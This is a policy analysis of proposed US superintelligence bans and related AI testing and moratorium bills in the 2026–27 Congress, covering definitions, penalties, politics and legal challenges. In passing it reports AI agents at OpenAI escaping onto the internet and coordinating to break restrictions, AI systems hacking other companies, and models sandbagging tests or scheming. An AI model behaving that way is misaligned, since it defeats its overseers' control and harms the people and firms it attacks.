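# Prospects for a superintelligence ban in the US Congress

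## What a federal ban would do and where Congress stands

A federal superintelligence ban would forbid anyone to build or release artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Supporters argue that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, and some think building one would most likely end in catastrophe for humanity. President Donald Trump describes superintelligence as a race the United States has to win. Many others want Congress to regulate the most powerful AI but have not endorsed a ban.

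The most direct proposal so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 23 September 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in elections six weeks later. As of 5 December 2026, neither chamber had voted on this or any other superintelligence ban.

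### Superintelligence and frontier models

Superintelligence ordinarily means a theoretical AI that would surpass both current models and "artificial general intelligence", a system that could equal human reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A criminal law needs a more precise definition, because a prosecutor has to show that a particular system meets it.

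*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that meets either of two tests. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Because the first test includes the word "match", the bill would ban a system that was only as good as people at a broad range of tasks, which in Roll Call's usage would be general intelligence and not yet superintelligence. The Associated Press, in a story that Fortune carried as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the test more narrowly, as covering a system that "exceeds" human ability.

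Other definitions are also in use. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a testing bill in September 2025. Its definition refers to long-term autonomous operation and "superhuman" cognitive performance, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket, which is a higher bar than matching people. President Trump has used the word more loosely. On 29 September 2026 he ordered executive agencies to replace the term AI with "Super Intelligence", as Franzen (2026) noted in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The order kept the existing statutory definition of AI, so it changed only the wording of government documents. An agency memo on "Super Intelligence" may now concern an ordinary chatbot, so any statute that bans superintelligence will have to define the term precisely.

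A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may not qualify today. Legislators who want a fixed threshold have tended to use the amount of computation that went into training. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets it at more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and lets the Secretary of Energy write a different definition if Congress approves it. Unlike capability, computation is easy to count before a model exists, but it is only a rough measure of what the model can do.

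### Bans, pauses, licenses and tests

A ban is permanent, while a pause lasts until a stated condition is met. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), contains only a pause. It would stop the construction of new data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI, until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers.

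Advocates do not always distinguish a ban from a pause. A draft of that moratorium bill by the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signers would lift the prohibition once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely, so it is strictly a pause, though possibly a very long one.

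Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. The United States handles new medicines in roughly this way. The Sanders–Casar bill would introduce licensing after the pause. Companies would submit their plans to the new department before developing a system and would need its final approval before releasing the system to the public.

A testing requirement is less strict than a ban. Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A company that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.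 The bill sets no passing grade, so a company that cooperated could release its model even if it did alarmingly badly. The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress, within 360 days, a recommendation for permanent oversight, including licensing.

In practice, these policies differ in who has to act when a system looks dangerous. Under a testing requirement, officials would need some other legal power to stop a release after a bad result. A licensing agency would only have to withhold its approval. A ban would have no approval process.

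### From draft to law

Any of these measures would have to travel the same route to become federal law:

1. A member of Congress writes the text, usually with help from the chamber's own legislative lawyers.
2. The member introduces the bill in the House or the Senate, where it receives a number.
3. The chamber refers the bill to the committee or committees responsible for its subject.
4. The committee holds a markup, a meeting at which its members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on.
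5. The full chamber debates the bill and votes on it, although in the Senate most bills first need 60 senators to agree to end debate.
6. The other chamber takes the bill through its own committees and its own vote.
7. If the two chambers have passed different versions, they settle on one text and each approves it.
8. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and a veto stands unless two thirds of those voting in each chamber override it.

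Sanders's data center moratorium stalled early. CongressDocket's page on the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists two actions, both on 25 March 2026: Sanders introduced the bill, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the same committee.

Each Congress lasts two years, and the current one, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the testing bill and the moratorium will lapse if they have not become law by then, as will every other bill. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but it starts from the second step with a new number, and cosponsors have to sign on again.

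### How the subject reached Congress

Congress first considered controlling powerful AI through licensing. In March 2023 an open letter urged laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Two months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, on which Blumenthal and Hawley were the senior Democrat and Republican, that a new agency should license the most capable models. Congress created no such agency. The two senators introduced their testing bill in 2025. Sanders gave a Senate speech on AI in February 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), a month before he introduced the data center moratorium. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computer systems.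 On 3 September the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited these break-ins as a reason for the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The office also noted that all three companies had promised to stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards, and it presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

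The Associated Press wrote in September that the Sanders–Casar bill faced "long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress". Republicans lost that control in the midterm elections of 3 November, by a margin that few had predicted.

Democrats have won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026). On 3 December, the Associated Press called the 260th, a Minnesota district, for Democrat Jake Johnson, who won by 317 votes after a recount. The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026), so Democrats will finish with 260 to 262 seats. No party has had a House majority this large since the 1990 elections, when Democrats won 267 seats.

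A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House when all 435 members vote. Even at 260 seats, Democrats could lose 42 of their members and still pass one without Republican help. The effect on a ban is less clear. In *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026), the political scientist Michele Swers says that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when its majority is narrow. With a wide majority, the party's leaders could pass a ban over the objections of their moderates, but Casar's Congressional Progressive Caucus would find it harder to force the leaders to act by threatening to withhold its votes from other bills.

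Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. That majority is comfortable for most purposes but four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on a ban. The last race settled was Alaska's, which the Associated Press called for Mary Peltola on 17 November (EconoTimes, *Peltola’s Alaska Victory Gives Democrats a 56-44 Senate Majority*, 2026).

On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York as majority leader. He beat Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the candidate of the more progressive wing, by 38 votes to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). AI does not seem to have been an issue between them. But the ban's sponsors come from the progressive wing, which favored Van Hollen, and Schumer will largely decide which bills reach the Senate floor. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries of New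 York is in line to become speaker.

Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump, who remains president until 20 January 2029, can veto any federal AI law. The administration has so far relied on promises from the industry. On the day of the order on terminology, technology executives signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies run their own safeguards and accept external audits and oversight by their boards. Franzen notes that the accord created no regulator, though its text left room for later legislation.

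### AI in the 2026 election

Few voters said that AI decided their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reviewed the polls four days before the election. In a New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote, which put the subject joint 19th. The economy came first with 22%. In battleground states, the share naming AI was just under 1%. Reuters and Ipsos instead asked about the most important problem facing the country, and 3% chose AI. Polling after the election produced similar results. At an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%.

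Campaigns, however, spent as though AI mattered more than that. In almost half of the key battleground races, the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in the public notes it uses to signal to outside groups what their advertisements should say. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Hashim and colleagues concluded that AI fed into larger worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills, and that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of it. Chow (2026) gave it more weight in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, arguing that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. The two accounts are compatible, since an issue can tip a close race even if almost nobody ranks it first.

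The clearest votes on AI were local. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 ballot contests involving data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican voters in the places that passed restrictions.

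The election also tested whether the industry's money could win races. Fortune (2026) reported that by June, super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had put more than $50 million into the AI fight, with about $22 million from groups that favor a light touch and nearly $28 million from groups that favor safety rules. The industry side's largest bet of the general election failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These losses are limited evidence that the money was ineffective, because Republicans lost all over the country in November and those candidates might well have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. The losses may still make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money.

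None of this amounts to a mandate for a ban on superintelligence, which most Democrats did not campaign on. The party's favorite line of attack on AI was tax breaks for data center developers, and the ballot measures were about buildings, power and water in particular towns. Opposition to a local data center does not imply opposition to training a system that outthinks people. Even on data centers, the party's strategists are divided. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said after the election, "I don’t think banning America from building these things is a good idea."

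The public still wants some action on AI. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a strong AI law in the first months of 2027. This law would impose tough safety standards and require the most powerful models to be tested and approved before release, but it would not ban superintelligence.

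## Writing the prohibition: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar published a one-page summary of their ban on 3 September 2026 and introduced the bill, now S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September. The wording changed between the summary and the bill, and the changes affect whether the ban would cover AI that companies already sell.

### The definition of superintelligence

The capability test in the September summary by Sanders and Casar covered AI that merely matched people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Reports on the introduced bill describe a stricter test. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, writes that a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a system that exceeds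 human cognitive ability. These are journalists' paraphrases, but neither covers a system that merely equals people. "Most" is also stricter than "a broad range". A system that outperformed people at thirty kinds of work out of a hundred would arguably cover a broad range, but not most.

The summary's other test concerned the disempowerment of humanity, and the introduced version adds humanity's destruction. Ganglani (2026) argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that this test could cover a narrow model with no general intelligence if the model could design a pathogen. That follows from Ganglani's paraphrase, "capable of causing" catastrophe. If the statute requires a system to both plan and execute the destruction, it probably wouldn't cover a tool that only produced a design.

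| Provision | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks |
| Disempowerment test | Can disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Dangerous traits | A new agency supervises their removal | No one may build or hold a system with a "precursor characteristic" |
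| Systems under the pause | "Advanced AI", with no threshold | AI trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more |
| Regulator | A cabinet-level agency | A Department of Artificial Intelligence that also grants company charters |

The ban described in the summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This clause would prevent a company from selling a model with one component missing and leaving customers to add it, but it would also require developers to predict how other people will modify their models. Retraining a model on new data, connecting it to software tools or running many copies as a team can each raise its performance considerably.

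### Applying the definition to a current model

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on public sale in late 2026, is a useful test case. In November, Anthropic reported that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often reviewers judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

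The evaluation organization METR instead measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, on tasks with checkable answers. It also found that in coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

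A prosecutor using the September summary could build a credible case on these figures. The summary does not specify which humans a system has to match. If the comparison is with an ordinary adult, the case is easy, since few adults could complete a professional animator's or architect's commission. Even against professionals, the model equaled or beat the human in about 41% of projects. The phrase "domains or tasks" also helps the prosecutor, because a broad range of tasks might all fall within a single field such as software.

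The defense would answer that a system that falls short on 59 of 100 projects does not match the people who completed all of them. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a long horizon on them is weak evidence of breadth, and a system with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. The defense could also quote Ganglani, who wrote in October that no model on the market came close to the definition. But a prosecutor relying on the word "match" could have cited a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence.

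The wording of 23 September makes the defense much easier because a system would have to exceed people in most tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on 41.3% of projects, which is below half even with ties included, so it would probably be legal on this measure. Its successors may not be, since the top score rose by almost 39 percentage points in about thirteen months. A bill that covered only a hypothetical machine when it was introduced in January 2027 could cover a product with millions of users by the time it became law.

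A drafter could remove much of the uncertainty by stating whom the system is compared with, what share of tasks it must do better on, and who runs the tests. Naming a particular benchmark would be a mistake, however, because companies could train their models to score just under the threshold, and Congress would have to amend the law whenever the benchmark went out of date.

### Precursor characteristics

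The bill's ban on systems that might lead to superintelligence may matter more in practice than its ban on superintelligence itself. The introduced text names six "precursor characteristics" and applies the term to any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and it would count a company's internal use as deployment.

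One listed trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reported that the list also covers systems that deceive humans, modify their own functions, or provide "uplift" in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning they make the weapons easier to design.

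Today's leading models very likely have several of these traits. Reason notes that the sponsors wrote in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. It also cites a METR estimate from early November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The deception trait is even broader on its face, since almost any chatbot will write a convincing lie if asked. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the AI that the leading laboratories now develop, which is the natural reading of the quoted wording.

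The sponsors may well intend this. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office proposed to ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". It pointed to an episode made public in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. These aims are hard to combine because the same general-purpose models write AI research code, help biologists and answer the public's questions. A company could keep the harmless uses only if it could remove the forbidden capability. The September summary assigned the new agency to supervise such removals, but researchers have had limited success in removing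 one skill from a trained model without damaging others.

A ban on possession also needs a transition period. Otherwise, a company whose existing model has a listed trait would be breaking the law as soon as the president signed the bill, when the department responsible for telling it what to remove would not yet exist.

In early November, after the election, Casar called for a narrower ban, on "RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" would be a priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar referred to S. 5493. But that bill, as Reason found, uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so most of the drafting remains to be done.

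A prohibition on AI self-improvement will be difficult to draft because self-improvement comes in degrees. Ganglani observes that software that automatically tunes a model's training settings is a weak form of self-improvement. A coding agent that writes and runs its own tests goes further. One possible rule would forbid an AI system to start training a successor unless a named person had approved the run. This rule is clear enough to enforce, but a company could satisfy it with an employee who approved every run without reading the plans.

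### The pause and the new department

The bill uses computing power to decide which systems to pause. According to Stan, its official section-by-section summary sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. This is not a large amount by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice as much. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in just under three days:

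10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours.

The pause would start at once and end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If a court took "fully staffed" literally, the pause might never end, because large federal departments always have vacancies. Even on a looser reading, it would probably last more than a year, because the department would have to hire most of its experts, propose regulations, take public comments and issue final rules. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002, took in most of its component agencies the following March, but those agencies already had staff, offices and rules.

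The president would have much control over how long this took. A president who disliked the pause could fill the department quickly and have it issue permissive rules, while one who favored the pause could leave posts empty. To limit this discretion, a drafter could set minimum contents for the rules and require Congress to vote before the pause ended, although the process could also stall at that vote.

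After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, as well as approval for each system. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of outside experts would give the department independent scientific advice but could not overrule it.

The president could dismiss the department's secretary, as with any other cabinet member. An administration that regarded AI development as a race could therefore approve nearly everything submitted to the department. The permanent ban is somewhat better protected, since the department could not license a superintelligence. But the Justice Department, which also answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute anyone who built one.

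### Destruction, penalties and foreign policy

The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built. This would be harder to verify than the destruction of a chemical weapons stockpile, which inspectors can watch burn. A trained model is a set of files, and a copy that fits on a few storage drives works as well as the original. For destruction to be meaningful, a statute would have to require companies to log every copy of a model's weights from the start of training and punish anyone who withheld one.

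A company would probably also sue for compensation for its losses under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The closest precedent, *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), favors the government. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when the state banned alcohol. It reasoned that a state that forbids a harmful use of property has not taken the property for itself.

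Individuals who violated the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani describes as a court order to dissolve the business. Banks already face a similar penalty under a 1992 federal statute, which lets regulators revoke the charter of a national bank convicted of money laundering. Most American technology companies get their charters from states such as Delaware, so the federal charter in S. 5493 would give the federal government one it could revoke.

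The sponsors compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The main nuclear offense, under the Atomic Energy Act, carries a harsher penalty, with a minimum of 25 years, but it applies only to people who knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon. S. 5493 would also punish reckless violations, according to Reason. In criminal law, recklessness means being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. A research director who approved a training run, hoping that the model would not learn to hack but knowing that it might, could be guilty if it did. Developers cannot fully predict what a larger model will learn, so this standard could reach many ordinary decisions at a frontier laboratory. The sponsors have a reason to want it, because a law that punished only deliberate violations would not cover the accident they fear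 most.

The bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The AI department would work on the agreements with the State Department. Congress can write a duty to pursue agreements into law and fund the diplomats, but the president conducts negotiations, and courts are very unlikely to order a president to pursue a treaty. Export controls are easier to make binding, because Congress can specify which goods may not leave the country.

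### What should trigger the ban

S. 5493 bases its permanent ban on capability and its pause on computing power. Capability is the more direct measure because it is what makes a system dangerous. But a developer can only estimate a model's abilities before training it. Tests can show that a model is illegal only after it exists, and a model that recognizes a test may perform below its ability. Precursor clauses are an attempt to intervene earlier. The advocacy group ControlAI took the same approach in Britain with its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would prohibit superintelligence and monitor and restrict its precursors.

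Computing power is easier to verify, because the government can check a company's figure against its chip purchases and electricity use. But the same number of operations produces more capability each year as training methods improve, so a threshold that covers only the most dangerous systems in 2027 may miss equally dangerous ones in 2029. Such a threshold can also cover a very large model that only predicts the weather.

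A statute could instead forbid developing AI with the intent of creating superintelligence. Some companies have made that intent easy to prove. Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and OpenAI has written openly about building superintelligence. Such a law would not depend on a disputed benchmark, but companies could respond by changing how they describe their work. Prosecutors would then have to look for evidence of intent in internal messages. The law also would not cover a company that reached superintelligence while aiming at something more modest.

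The remaining option is to let a regulator decide what the ban covers. Federal drug law already works this way. Congress wrote general criteria, officials add particular substances to a list, and making or selling a listed drug becomes a crime. The Supreme Court upheld a fast-track version of this arrangement in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Under a similar AI law, companies would have clear notice that a particular system or training method was illegal once officials listed it, and officials could update the list as the technology changed. But the decision would move from Congress to the executive branch, and the list might stay empty under a president who opposed the ban.

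A bill can combine these approaches. It could require companies to report training runs above a computing threshold, have evaluators test the resulting models at intervals, and make it a crime to continue development after an adverse finding by the regulator. To keep an unwilling administration from ignoring the law, Congress could also write a few clear prohibitions into the statute, such as a ban on copying a model's weights out of a secure facility after the model fails a test.

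### Vagueness and the First Amendment

Whatever trigger Congress chose, companies would challenge the law in court. One likely claim is that it is too vague. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids and for officials to enforce it consistently.

The precursor definition looks most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court held that judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk and no way to know how much risk was enough. A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence raises both problems, and nobody has yet seen superintelligence.

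The government would have good replies. *Johnson* rested partly on the fact that judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime. The Court did not cast doubt on the many laws that apply phrases such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and a prosecutor under S. 5493 would have a real model to test. The Court has also been more tolerant of imprecise rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers and ask regulators for guidance, and of laws that punish only people who knew what they were doing. On that last point, the bill's recklessness standard helps the government less than a knowledge requirement would.

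Congress could reduce the risk considerably by making the six traits a complete list, setting a measurable threshold for each and dropping "could lead to" as a separate test. A severability clause would keep the core ban in force if a court struck down the precursor ban.

The First Amendment claim would rest on the idea that computer code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order regulated what the program did, even if the program also conveyed ideas. A ban on training and running dangerous systems fits this reasoning well. Courts would then probably ask whether the law served an important interest without burdening much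 more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court assumed that a similar standard applied in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law that barred the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court gave considerable weight to Congress's judgment about national security.

Some clauses would be harder to defend. Whether a system deceives people depends on what it tells them, so a company would argue that the clause on deception regulates the content of speech. Courts usually review such rules much more strictly. The ban on funding could reach a foundation that paid for academic research on a listed trait, including research on how to detect it. And a requirement to get approval before release resembles the licensing of publications. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that licensing systems must provide quick decisions and prompt review by a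 judge. The sponsors could remove two obvious grounds for challenge, while giving up little, by setting deadlines for the department and exempting safety research.

### Objections to the bill

Many of the bill's critics share its premise that advanced AI is dangerous. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal to end the race between their countries.

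The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in opposing the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he objected to a permanent ban that the United States would adopt alone. He supported a federal AI agency, which he had recommended to the Senate in 2023, and accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. He also noted that Sanders's own post about the bill mentioned only an immediate global pause, which Marcus considered easier to defend.

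The sponsors reject calls for moderation because they consider the danger too great. Sanders compared the situation to driving toward a cliff, where easing off the gas is not enough. Casar has argued that companies should not set their own level of acceptable risk, because voluntary commitments are "not how this works in any other industry". This is a strong argument for binding rules, but Steinhauser and Marcus already accept the need for some, and it is not a reason to make the ban on superintelligence permanent. Congress can repeal any statute, so a ban that lasted until a stated scientific condition was met would offer much the same protection and would probably lose fewer allies.

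The complaint that America would be acting alone is harder to answer. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The sponsors reply that the bill directs the government to seek one, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi. But the domestic pause would begin immediately, whether or not China agreed to anything. A drafter could make part of the pause depend on a foreign commitment, but that would give Beijing some control over when American law took effect.

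### Restricting construction instead of capability

Sanders's earlier bill would pause construction of new data centers, so it doesn't need to define superintelligence. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it in March 2026 as a way to allow time for stronger federal safeguards, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

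The text published by the U.S. Senate covers any facility, whatever its size, that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any facility with a capacity above 20 megawatts if the site has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Inspectors can measure a site's power capacity, while there is not yet a way to measure superintelligence. But the power test could also cover a large data center that has nothing to do with AI.

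The moratorium would stop upgrades as well as new construction, so a company could not replace the chips in an existing data center with faster ones. It would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from job losses and sharing the companies' wealth with the public. New data centers would also have to avoid raising electricity bills, avoid harming the climate, do without government subsidies, create union jobs and win the consent of the communities around them. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. Most of these conditions have little to do with whether AI escapes human control, but they give labor and environmental groups reasons to support the bill that a ban confined to superintelligence does not.

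The moratorium leaves a large gap in preventing superintelligence, because companies could keep training on computers they already have, and better methods can produce a more capable model from the same hardware. The bill also contains no fine or prison term of its own. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but a developer willing to risk those permits would face no further penalty under the bill. S. 5493 has much stronger penalties and would apply wherever the training took place.

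The moratorium is stricter abroad than at home because it would require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The bill's opening findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both have said they would support slowing down if others did too, and the export rule is meant to pressure those others. But comparable laws would have to include product approval, shared wealth and community consent. Hardly any country has such laws, so the rule would cut off Britain and Japan as well as China.

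## Starting with mandatory testing instead of a ban

Several AI safety bills from 2025 and 2026 would leave superintelligence legal but require companies to submit their models for testing, hire independent auditors or keep a working off switch. Some supporters of a ban see such a law as a first step toward one, while others fear Congress would pass it instead of a ban. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the law covers unreleased models and whether it lets an official stop a company from going ahead.

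### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The text of S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a commercial system above its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bill applies to a company as soon as it takes steps to start the training run, so officials could request its code and data before the model existed. It also bars companies from deploying a system without complying, but "deploy" only means giving people outside the company access, including by publishing a model for anyone to download. A company could therefore use an untested model in its own laboratory, where AI would do the research that might lead to superintelligence.

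The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the evaluation program. Its testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators about its abilities or goals. They also include significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which no laboratory test can measure. Expert teams would try to break each model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those of real attackers. Each company would then receive a formal report on the risks.

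The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and might be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. A system must meet all three criteria. Matching human performance is enough for the second, so CongressDocket's word "superhuman" overstates it. The department would use the definition only to decide what to look for, and nobody would go to prison under it, so its vagueness matters much less than it would in a ban.

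The program's duties are the bill's closest link to a prohibition. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to develop options for "preventing or managing" it, including "potential nationalization". The department would also have to give Congress a plan that proposed licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. A ban would need such monitoring for enforcement.

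Congress would not have to vote on any of this. If the bill became law on 31 March 2027, the program would have to start by 29 June, and the plan would be due on 25 March 2028, in the middle of the presidential primaries. The department would update the plan every year until the program expired in 2034, unless Congress renewed it.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, notes that the department would gain no power to regulate developers, but calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. "Certain" is too strong, because the program is temporary and, as the post points out, comes with no new funding. As of June 2026, the U.S. Senate had taken no action on the bill since referring it to committee in September 2025.

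### What the fine would cost OpenAI

The bill's fine of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply has no maximum.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). The quarter had 92 days, so the minimum fine would have been:

92 × $1 million = $92 million, or 0.92% of revenue

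OpenAI earned about $109 million a day, so it would have covered each day's fine in roughly 13 minutes. A company that expected a new model to raise its sales by even 1% could treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

The deterrent would be somewhat stronger than the minimum fine, because a judge could impose more and a company that openly defied a federal statute would risk losing government contracts and alarming its investors. But the bill doesn't specify how much more a judge should impose, and it doesn't mention court orders to withdraw a model. A fine set as a share of revenue would rise as the industry grows. A fine of 10% of daily revenue would have cost OpenAI about $11 million a day.

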